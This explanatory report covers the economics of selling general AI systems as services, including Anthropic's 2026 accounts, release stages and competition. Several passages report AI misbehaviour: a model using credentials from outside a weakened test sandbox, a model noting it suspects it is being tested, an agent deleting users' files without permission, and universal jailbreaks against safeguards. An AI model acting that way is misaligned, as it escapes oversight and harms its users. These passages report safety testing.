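# Competition to sell general AI systems as services, and its effect on release and safety

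## What is sold when a general AI system is sold as a service

A general AI system is built on one large trained model and can be used for many kinds of task, such as drafting contracts, answering medical questions or writing software. A few companies, called developers here, train such systems at or near the limit of current capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most developers try to earn this money back by selling access. In this arrangement, called an AI service, the model stays on computers that the developer or a partner company runs, and customers send requests to it.

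Developers compete for the same customers, and each decides largely for itself when a new model is ready to sell. Some people argue that a company afraid of losing customers to a faster rival will test less and release sooner. Others expect customers to pay for a system they can trust, which would make care profitable. Both arguments depend on what the companies sell and how they bring it to market.

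### One request, from the screen and back

Suppose a programmer at an insurance company asks Claude Fable 5.2 why a piece of code fails. Anthropic, a San Francisco developer, put this model on sale in November 2026. Most of the work behind the answer happened long before the question. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, the developer refines the model for use, for instance by rewarding wanted answers and penalising unwanted ones, and tests it between rounds.

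The programmer's question goes to a data centre, where software splits it into tokens, the small units of text, code or image that a model reads and writes. Classifiers, separate programs that sort requests, check it for dangerous uses. If one of them flags a request, such as one for code that exploits a security flaw, the customer gets an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If none flags the question, the model writes its reply one token at a time, and the tokens are sent over the internet to the programmer's screen.

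Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Every token takes computing, so the cost of inference grows with use, whereas the developer pays to train a given model once, however many people use it. Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more computing per question.

The programmer can pay a fixed monthly subscription or buy metered access, which is charged by the token. Metered access usually comes through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's own software send requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a 2,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs 5.6 cents. Businesses that pay by the token bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

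The programmer can also hand over the whole job of finding the fault, repairing it, running the tests and reporting back. This takes an agent, a model joined to tools (a file system, a web browser, some form of memory) and to software that lets it plan and act over many steps with little supervision. A single instruction can set off a long chain of inference. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports an extreme case, a demonstration by Anthropic in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system.

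An agent can also act on a mistake before a person has a chance to catch it, whereas a chatbot's bad advice normally has no effect until a person acts on it. Several people who used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for regular work reported that it had deleted files without their permission, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77*. An OpenAI employee replied that such cases were very rare and came from unsafe configurations.

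### The same model without the service

A developer can put the same weights to use in other ways. It can license a copy to another company, much as firms license other software. It can publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model (open weights). Or it can keep the model for its own work (internal use). The differences that matter for safety are how the developer makes money from the model, how much it can see of the model's use, and how much control it keeps over that use.

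| | Who pays | Who can watch the use | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI service | Customers, by subscription or by the token | The developer, within its privacy terms, and possibly a partner that runs the model | The developer, at any time, sometimes on a government's order |
| Licensed software | The licensee, under a contract | Mainly the licensee | The developer, as far as the contract allows |
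| Open weights | Users pay for their own computing and often owe the developer nothing | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, once copies have spread |
| Internal use | The developer | The developer | The developer |

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave three reasons for choosing a service when it opened its first API. OpenAI (2020) wrote that selling access would help pay for research, and that the models were so large that few other organisations could have run them anyway. The third reason was misuse. The company could not foresee what people would do with the model, and through an API it could cut off a harmful user or narrow access later, which it could not do after publishing the weights. Both the commercial reason and the safety reason therefore depend on the seller keeping the weights. A developer can also license a model that it sells as a service. Three months after opening the API,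 OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3, the model behind it, to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products.

A company that sells a model as a service can withdraw it. In the summer of 2026 the US government had Anthropic restrict access to an earlier model, Fable 5, because it was useful for cyberattacks. The government then lifted the restriction, and Anthropic restored the model to users worldwide on 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Neither step would have been possible with open weights. A hosting site can take down its copy, but Bengio and colleagues point out that people who have already downloaded the model keep theirs, can strip out its safeguards and need not install later fixes. Open weights also let poorer users and outside researchers study and adapt a model they could never have afforded to train. For this reason some developers release open weights, and others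 combine the two approaches. OpenAI, for example, published two open-weight models in August 2025 while continuing to sell its strongest ones as a service.

AI systems that developers use only internally get the least outside scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues found that the public and policymakers know little about them. These systems have no customers who could complain, and a developer can keep benefiting from a model it has not yet put on sale.

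### The steps of a release, and where a company can wait

A release runs roughly in this order: training ends, the developer's staff begin to use the model, the developer and outsiders test it for dangers, a few vetted customers get access, everyone gets access, and eventually the developer retires the model. The steps overlap a good deal. Developers also test during training, and their staff often use the model while testing continues.

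A company can hold back even before a model is trained. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The article drew on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

Once training ends, a company could next pause before using the model internally. It might reasonably do so, since an agent acting freely in the developer's own systems can do damage there too. But a model also first becomes valuable through internal use. Before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, its engineers used the model for software migrations that the company describes as otherwise infeasible. A developer can therefore delay selling a model without delaying its own use of it.

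Safety testing is done before release to find out what harm a model can do or help others do. Developers do much of it themselves and invite outsiders to do part of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, were among those who tested the model behind Fable 5.2. A company can wait for the results, or change the model and test again. It can also set a release date first and fit the testing into the time that remains.

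Restricted access means that only vetted users can use the model, or some of its abilities. The developer can see how the model is used in practice while it still has few users. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to "trusted partners", at the request of the US government, and then to the public on 9 July 2026. In tests before the public release, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks within hours. These are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests, in this case for cyberattacks. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release. A company can also keep access to a model restricted indefinitely. Anthropic sells the model behind Fable 5.2 under a second name, Mythos 5.2, with weaker restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Only organisations that pass Anthropic's checks can buy direct access to Mythos 5.2.

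At general release, the model becomes available to any paying customer. The company can still pause or narrow the service after that, as Fable 5 showed, but by then customers have built the model into their work and will notice. A model is retired when its developer stops running it for customers. Fable 5.2 will be retired no earlier than 9 November 2027, a year after its release, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

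### Four kinds of safety work

"Safety" covers several activities with different costs, and competition need not affect them all alike.

Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios to test whether it would break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that the company had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox. Help Net Security reported that the model used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 also wrote more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic concedes makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. The fall is therefore hard to interpret, since it may reflect both better behaviour and better recognition of tests.

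Safeguards limit harm once people are using the model. They include trained refusals, the classifiers that screened the programmer's question, and checks on who holds an account. They also interfere with harmless work. Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor in early testing, and says the protection is as strong as before. If so, customers benefited with no loss of safety, but the evidence for both claims comes from Anthropic, which sells the model.

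Protecting the model from theft matters because a stolen model is worse than a published one. The thief gets the strongest system available, and its developer never decided to release it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could hold off the most capable attackers. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights, by training its own model on the outputs (distillation). Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation as well.

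The last category is research on making models behave as intended, which researchers usually call alignment. It is meant to change what a model tends to do, whereas safeguards are meant to catch bad results. It includes work on better training methods and attempts to understand a model's inner workings.

These activities affect a release date differently. Testing a finished model and adding safeguards happen between the end of training and the first sale, so the time they take matters to a company in a hurry. Security and alignment research continue all year and mostly compete with product work for staff, chips and money. A company could cut either kind of work without cutting the other.

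### From a text interface to hired agents

The business of selling general AI systems as services is six years old. OpenAI opened its API to a limited group of users on 11 June 2020. *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) described it as the company's first commercial product, although The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the first two months were free. The API took in text and returned text, and customers had to build their own products around it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, added a chat window, so anyone with an account could use the model. It was also free at first, and OpenAI (2022) called it a research preview and asked for feedback on its weaknesses. By 2026 developers were selling agents that write software and do office work, and customers were moving towards the most capable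 models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that between April and November of that year, the average business user's weekly requests to the company's large reasoning models grew 3.5-fold, while requests of all kinds grew 1.4-fold.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the main sellers at the top of the market. All three released new models within ten days in November 2026, and OpenAI set the same token prices for GPT-6.2 Astra that Anthropic had set for Fable 5.2 eight days earlier. Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, sell models that were a few months behind the leaders in July, according to an estimate by the Center for AI Safety. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI compete from China. Alibaba charges far less, with TecAdmin listing Qwen4-Max at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens.

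Some competing sellers also do business with each other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models to their own customers and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest investors.

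## Why developers need many paying customers soon

By the time a model goes on sale, its developer has already spent a great deal and committed to spend more. It has paid for training, and it signs contracts for computers a year or more before it knows how many customers will want to use them. Only inference costs money at roughly the same time as it brings money in.

### One model for every trade

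In a simplified example, a model costs $1 billion to train, and each customer pays $200 a year and costs $100 a year to serve. Each customer then contributes $100 a year towards training, so the developer needs ten million customers to recover the $1 billion within a year. With only one million, it would have to charge each of them $1,100. In general, if training costs *F*, serving one customer costs *c* and there are *n* customers, the average cost per customer is *F*/*n* + *c*, which falls towards *c* as *n* grows.

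*c* is substantial for an AI service, unlike for ordinary software, where one more copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing. A developer that charges less than the cost of inference loses more money with each new customer, so growth helps only if the price covers *c*.

The formula also explains why developers prefer one general system to many specialised ones. If the same model can draft contracts and repair code, the cost of training it can be spread across lawyers and programmers, though the developer may have to train the model further for each trade. Daily Sabah credits Anthropic's early focus on coding with bringing in its business customers.

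The formula leaves out time. Developers want the customers soon because a model earns most while it is among the best on sale, and that period is short. Anthropic was selling Fable 5 in July 2026 and had a better model, Fable 5.2, by November.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic has published more about these costs than any other company whose main business is selling general AI systems. It filed the registration statement for its share sale on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. The figures below come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, except those for the first quarter, which are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including research.

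| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.73 billion | loss of $1.67 billion |
| April to June | $11.56 billion | profit of $0.97 billion |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | loss of $0.57 billion |

Anthropic's first-half revenue was therefore $16.3 billion, with an operating loss of $693 million. Its net loss for the same six months was $80.7 billion, but about 90% of that involved no spending. Hindustan Times reports that $72.4 billion of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, mainly because Anthropic had become more valuable. Anthropic had raised money through these notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 million and may swap the loan for shares worth $1 million at the time. If the share price triples, the investor's claim is worth $3 million, and the company records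 the extra $2 million as a loss although it has paid out nothing.

Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, out of $34.5 billion in operating costs, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). In the three years before that, computing had cost more than the company's revenue. But in the second quarter of 2026, revenue was almost 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while computing costs were four times as high.

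This is roughly what would happen if a large fixed cost were spread over growing use. It isn't proof, because the computing figure combines training with inference, and a fall in the cost of answering each request would look much the same to outsiders.

Anthropic's accounts are also some evidence against the idea that a developer needs *many* customers. newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that five customers supplied 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, or about $8.3 billion. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers it had a year earlier were now spending roughly nine times as much. A few heavy users can bring in as much revenue as millions of subscribers, but losing one of them reduces revenue far more than losing one subscriber.

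### Computers ordered before the customers arrive

Anthropic usually books its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It has to guess how much its customers will want, and it can guess too high or too low.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic underestimated demand, so it bought $5 billion of computing at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts. Anthropic named this as a main cause of the quarter's operating loss, together with a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Although customers wanted more than it could supply that quarter, Anthropic needs more of them to pay for what it has agreed to buy in later years.

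By 10 November, Anthropic had signed commitments of about $901 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, with about $452 billion due before the end of 2030, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports an estimated further $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements that the total excludes because they have no fixed dollar amount.

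Anthropic can't easily get out of most of this. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), relaying Reuters, gives an earlier count of these commitments as at least $518 billion over ten years. Anthropic either cannot cancel about 80% of that sum or must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. By contrast, many of its large customers have no long-term contract, as Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* points out, and could cut their spending within weeks if switching to another seller were cheap enough.

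#### The SpaceXAI contract

Anthropic rents computers from its rival SpaceXAI. In May 2026 the agreed price was $1.25 billion a month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that several extensions will raise this to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

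That is $9.3 billion a quarter, equal to about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 55% of its revenue in the third. It is also nearly as much as the roughly $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing from all its suppliers in the third quarter. Anthropic paid less than the full rate in both quarters because much of the capacity had not yet arrived, so these percentages compare a future bill with past revenue. Anthropic can comfortably afford the bill if its revenue keeps growing as it did in 2026.

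If sales stalled, this contract would be one of the easier ones to leave. Its minimum terms end in January and March 2027, and after that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic would owe at most about $19 billion for the first half of 2027. It could then avoid the rest of the $120.5 billion that newspapers usually quote, which is a ceiling on spending.

The other commitments would cause more trouble. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the company would take in about $68 billion over the following year and owe about $71 billion in contracted payments, so it would be short before paying any salaries. By the end of 2030 it would have taken in about $288 billion, while $452 billion in payments would have come due, a gap of $164 billion. Its other costs ran at about $5 billion a quarter in 2026, and at that rate they would add almost $90 billion, although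 some of them involve no cash. To cover the shortfall, Anthropic had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it raised about $105 billion more in November. It could probably last about four years, by which time it would have spent nearly everything investors had given it.

This calculation is crude. Cancelling the SpaceXAI contract in the middle of 2027 would save up to $93 billion by the end of 2029. Anthropic also manages its chips as a single pool and moves them to whatever work is most productive, so it could train larger models on capacity that customers didn't want. But that research wouldn't bring in money to pay the supplier until it led to something Anthropic could sell.

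### Older abilities get cheaper

A developer can't count on today's prices lasting either. While only one model can do a job well, its seller can charge much more than the cost of inference. Once several rivals can do the same job, or anyone can download an open-weight model that does it, the price falls towards that cost. The cost also tends to fall as chips improve and developers get similar results from smaller models.

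In November 2026, the short question and answer that cost 5.6 cents on Fable 5.2 would have cost 0.75 cents on Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. The models are not equally good, and the more expensive one may well be better value for hard work. But for any job that both do well enough, Anthropic charges more than seven times as much as Alibaba. Prices from a single date don't show how fast the price of a given ability falls.

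OpenAI has cut the prices of its lower-cost models and told investors that usage rose as a result and that more cuts were possible, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

When prices fall, a developer needs more customers to cover its training costs. In the example at the start of this section, the customer paid $200 and cost $100 to serve. If competition pushes the price down to $150 while inference still costs $100, each customer contributes half as much, and the developer needs twenty million customers instead of ten million. Cheaper inference partly offsets the lower price but doesn't reduce the cost of training. A developer can charge a high price again for a while by releasing a better model, but it has to pay to train that model too.

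### What investors pay for

Developers get money from investors as well as customers. For three years, Anthropic spent more on computing than it made in revenue, and investors covered the difference because they expected growth.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, and its founders sold about 23 million more. Together with a private sale of $26 billion to technology companies, this raised more than $107 billion, of which about $105 billion went to Anthropic. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at the offer price at around $1.5 trillion. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and the company had just made an operating loss. Investors would probably not have paid this much unless they expected sales to grow.

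Investors also seem to have reacted quickly when growth slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters, which would be very fast for almost any other company, but it had more than doubled in the quarter before. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors lowered their estimate of the company's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after Anthropic showed them financial details in October.

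It is hard to say how much of the drop came from slower growth, because investors were losing confidence in AI companies generally. A 6.4% fall in the Nasdaq 100 index on 5 November brought some estimates down to $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the weaker quarter partly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's releases and being impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, one disappointing generation of models can reduce both a developer's sales and its value to investors.

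A new model can presumably help in the same way. Anthropic presented Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and published the price range for its shares the next day, according to *Anthropic peilt 1,4 Billionen US-Dollar Bewertung an* (Gerke, 2026). The timing may be a coincidence, as OpenAI and Google also released models that month without selling shares to the public.

OpenAI has been raising money on similar terms. The Paypers reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new investment, and that it hurried to secure commitments before Anthropic's listing. One person told Reuters that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion, which it expected to rise to $70 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI declined to comment. The valuation is about 25 times the $50 billion figure, close to Anthropic's ratio.

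Annualised revenue gives companies more reason to release quickly than a year's accounts do. Companies define it differently. Anthropic, for example, multiplies what customers paid for metered use over the last 28 days by 13, then adds a month's subscriptions multiplied by 12. Sales from a successful release shortly before a fundraising round are therefore counted as if they had lasted a year. If the release slips by two months and misses the round, it adds nothing to the figure investors see.

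Outside shareholders have little direct say over Anthropic. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's seven founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Investors who want faster releases can't vote for them. But they can refuse to put up more money, and Anthropic may well need it. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), the company warned in its filing that it might have to seek new financing "sooner than expected". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also said he hopes to borrow in future, and lenders care a good deal about steady income.

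### Developers with other income

Google and Meta can pay for AI with income from advertising and other businesses. If developers release early because they need revenue, these two should be under less pressure to do so.

Google is unusually well protected if its own models have a poor year, because it also earns money when Anthropic does well. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google for computing. In the third quarter of 2025, Google's parent, Alphabet, reported $10.7 billion in net gains on shares it held, partly from Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, can pay for computers that its own customers don't fill by renting them out. One customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it was Anthropic.

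So these companies could survive a stall in AI sales that would put Anthropic in serious difficulty. They may still release models just as quickly. Google released a new model in the same ten days of November as Anthropic and OpenAI. Unlike Anthropic, Google also has a search advertising business to protect, and people who put their questions to a rival's chatbot see fewer of Google's adverts. A company in that position may want to release quickly even if its AI service never makes a profit.

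Meta now spends more than it wants to fund from its own income. In the autumn of 2026 it was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, its largest share sale ever, and it will have to persuade buyers that its AI spending will pay off. So income from other businesses probably removes the danger of running out of money, but it leaves several reasons to hurry. One month of releases and one fundraising plan are limited evidence, and a proper test would compare how long each company holds back finished models over several years.

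### Selling to pay for a mission

Developers often explain their sales differently. They say that their goal is the research, or the good it might do, and that customers pay for it. OpenAI gave funding its research as one reason for opening its API in 2020. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to weigh its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI, against its shareholders' financial interests.

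The explanation deserves to be taken seriously, but most of what developers do fits it and the profit motive equally well. A company needs revenue to cover its computing contracts whether it wants profit or wants to do expensive research. Even the kind of research it does may not reveal its motive. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's central plan is to have AI systems take over the work of improving AI systems, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company could pursue that plan for the money or for its mission.

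A shortage of computing is better evidence, because the developer has to choose between customers and research. In 2026, Anthropic's subscribers were running into usage limits, and some were moving to OpenAI's coding product. Anthropic rented SpaceX's computers and doubled one of the main limits, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026). A company that puts customers first might do this, but so might one determined to protect its research, since Anthropic bought additional capacity, at considerable cost. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know how Anthropic divided its computing between research and customers before, during and after the shortage.

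What a company does with its money is weaker evidence. Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by the end of September and still had most of it, so it didn't need to sell shares in November to cover its immediate expenses. But with commitments of $901 billion, either kind of company would want more cash. Anthropic also doesn't expect to pay dividends soon, but fast-growing companies rarely do. It plans to give 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which suggests that its founders care about more than their own wealth, which came to nearly $150 billion in shares at the offer price. The planned gift isn't evidence of how hard they will push for sales in the meantime.

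A sincere mission might not reduce the pressure at all. People who believe the world is safer with their company in the lead have a strong reason to keep it there, which takes revenue. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that safety and profit support each other because businesses want models they can understand and control. Where he is right, a company devoted to safety would make the same choices as one devoted to profit. Their choices would differ only when safety reduces sales, for example when a finished model needs another three months of testing and a rival's model is already on the market.

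## What a developer loses by releasing later than its rivals

Suppose two developers finish equally good models on the same day. One starts selling in March, and the other tests for two more months and starts in May. The second developer never gets back the sales it missed in March and April, and it may also lose sales after May. If customers divide evenly between the two from then on, the early seller gained only two months of sales. If 55% of them still buy from the early seller in December, its earlier release has given it a lasting extra share of customers. Economists call that extra share, or the profit from it, a first-mover advantage.

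In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) use *k* for the early seller's market share after its rival arrives. If *k* is one half, being early has no lasting effect. In their example, *k* is 0.55. They assume the two products are equally good, which separates first-mover advantage from the advantage of having the better model. These advantages are hard to separate in real markets, because a new model is often the best on sale when it appears, and customers may stay only until something better comes along.

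OpenAI was selling access to its models before Anthropic existed. Yet Anthropic passed it in number of business customers in April 2026, according to data from the finance software company Ramp, reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI's early start may have slowed Anthropic down, but it didn't prevent this. A first-mover advantage in AI services would need a more specific source than an early start, and economists usually point to user data, better research tools and the difficulty of switching providers.

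### Data from users

Users show a developer where its model fails when they rephrase questions, correct answers and make rare requests that nobody thought to include in training. The developer can use this material to refine the model, as far as its privacy terms allow. A better model attracts more users, who supply more data. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it plans to improve its models through customer feedback.

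Choi and colleagues cite the Portuguese and British competition authorities in support of this loop, but the argument does not establish how much a model gains from, say, six extra weeks of data. They also cite Hagiu and Wright (2025), who argue that the loop is weaker when rivals can get similar data or when additional data soon stops improving a model much. Rivals do seem able to get similar data fairly often, since many people ask several sellers' systems the same kinds of questions.

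Releasing a model also gives rivals something to learn from. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's description of distillation campaigns in which three Chinese developers collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The paper also gives an older example in which rivals didn't need to copy anything. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release showed other developers that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

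### Models that help to build the next model

A developer with better models than its rivals can use them to write code and run experiments for its next model, and so pull further ahead. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). It is hard to tell from this figure how much Claude speeds up development, since much of the code may be routine and people may still decide which experiments to run.

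This advantage comes from internal use, so it is mostly a reason to finish a model early rather than to release it early. A developer that finishes a model in March, uses it in its own research and starts selling it in May loses two months of revenue but very little of the research benefit. It would lose that benefit only if it also kept the model from its own staff, or if the lost revenue left it with less computing power for research.

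Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead would last. Research usually brings diminishing returns, and developers would still be short of chips and electricity, so rivals could catch up once their own models were good enough to help with research. They accept that the lead could last if each improvement made the next one easier at an ever faster rate. One would then expect a single company to pull further ahead of the others.

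### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 ranked first for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the summer of 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

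The seven weeks are per model, and a company can replace its own leader. Epoch AI gives these scores to four OpenAI models:

| OpenAI model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 |

Anthropic's best models over the same months scored 155.6 (Opus 4.6, in February), 156.3 (Opus 4.7, in April) and 161.0 (Fable 5, in June). On these figures, OpenAI appears to have led for about six months, during which its leading model changed three times. The count of 17 therefore overstates how often one company overtook another.

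OpenAI's lead was very small, though. The error ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 both run from about 158 to about 170, so nobody can say with confidence which was better. The scores can also change later, because Epoch AI re-estimates them all together when new results come in. No company appears to be pulling far ahead. According to Epoch AI, even models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026.

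### What it costs a customer to leave

A bank that has built a model into its loan checks has written instructions to suit that model, tested the results and had its compliance staff approve them. If it switches to another seller, it must repeat much of this work. People who use a chatbot privately lose less by switching, mainly their past conversations and what the system has learned about their preferences.

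If such costs are high, a customer won early can bring in revenue for years. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, says that Anthropic needs to win business customers quickly and become part of how they work. The company seems to be succeeding. Financial Express reports that in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of Anthropic's customers spending at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and one of its own applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025.

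*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that customers keep using older model versions after stronger ones appear. The paper suggests that they prefer a version that has already passed their tests, but notes that a snapshot of use can't show how slowly they switch. Most spending at Anthropic seems to move to newer models quickly. More than 80% of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Both findings can be true if a few settled applications stay on old versions while the heavy spenders upgrade. But customers who have to test a new version anyway can test a rival's model at the same time, and may switch to it.

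#### Studies of who stays

Researchers can observe some of this on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to many sellers' models. Customers there can change models unusually easily, so technical obstacles explain little of the loyalty that remains. *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use, found that no single model dominated. It also found that some groups of early users stayed with a model through later updates, and it attributes their loyalty to the model having been the first to meet a need of theirs. If so, being first to do a particular job well may matter more than leading a general index.

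*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) followed new users of five developers' models for twelve weeks, long enough to include a typical change in which developer leads. The number of accounts per developer ranged from 0.5 million (Anthropic) to 2.1 million (DeepSeek). Experienced users stayed with a model longer than others. However, the study counts an account as retained if it is active at all, even if its owner has moved nine-tenths of the work to another seller.

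Many people use more than one AI assistant. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two, and the average was 2.8. The paper takes this as a sign of low switching costs. Someone with accounts at two companies can move work to the better model on the day it comes out and move it back just as easily, so a late developer would lose these customers quickly but might also regain them quickly.

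Customers also switch models because of price. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US developers handled 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The two shares cover slightly different groups of sellers, and total use of the US developers' models was still rising.

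A developer's share of tokens is also a poor guide to its share of spending. Yeni Şafak reports that on Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models went from 13% of text traffic in April 2026 to more than half in August, while Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers may have sent their bulk work to cheap models and kept paying Anthropic for difficult work.

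Large companies probably find it harder to switch suppliers than OpenRouter users do. In a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, 47% said that their firm would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut off the service tomorrow. Zapier sells software that connects other companies' tools, so it benefits from this worry. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) discusses the poll alongside an actual shutdown, the withdrawal of Anthropic's top models in summer 2026. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer at the software firm Avantra, says that teams which had planned for losing a supplier barely noticed, while the rest had to scramble. His account suggests that customers can make switching easier by preparing for it.

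### Did customers leave Anthropic in the summer of 2026?

Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to competition from GPT-6 Astra. This slowdown is not enough to conclude that customers leave as soon as a rival has a better model.

OpenAI began selling Astra only in September, so its release can explain little of what happened in July and August. Anthropic wasn't clearly behind when Astra arrived, either. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, put Claude Fable 5.1 first and Astra second that month. Anthropic was also short of computing power that quarter, and a seller that can't serve all its customers grows more slowly even if none of them wants to leave.

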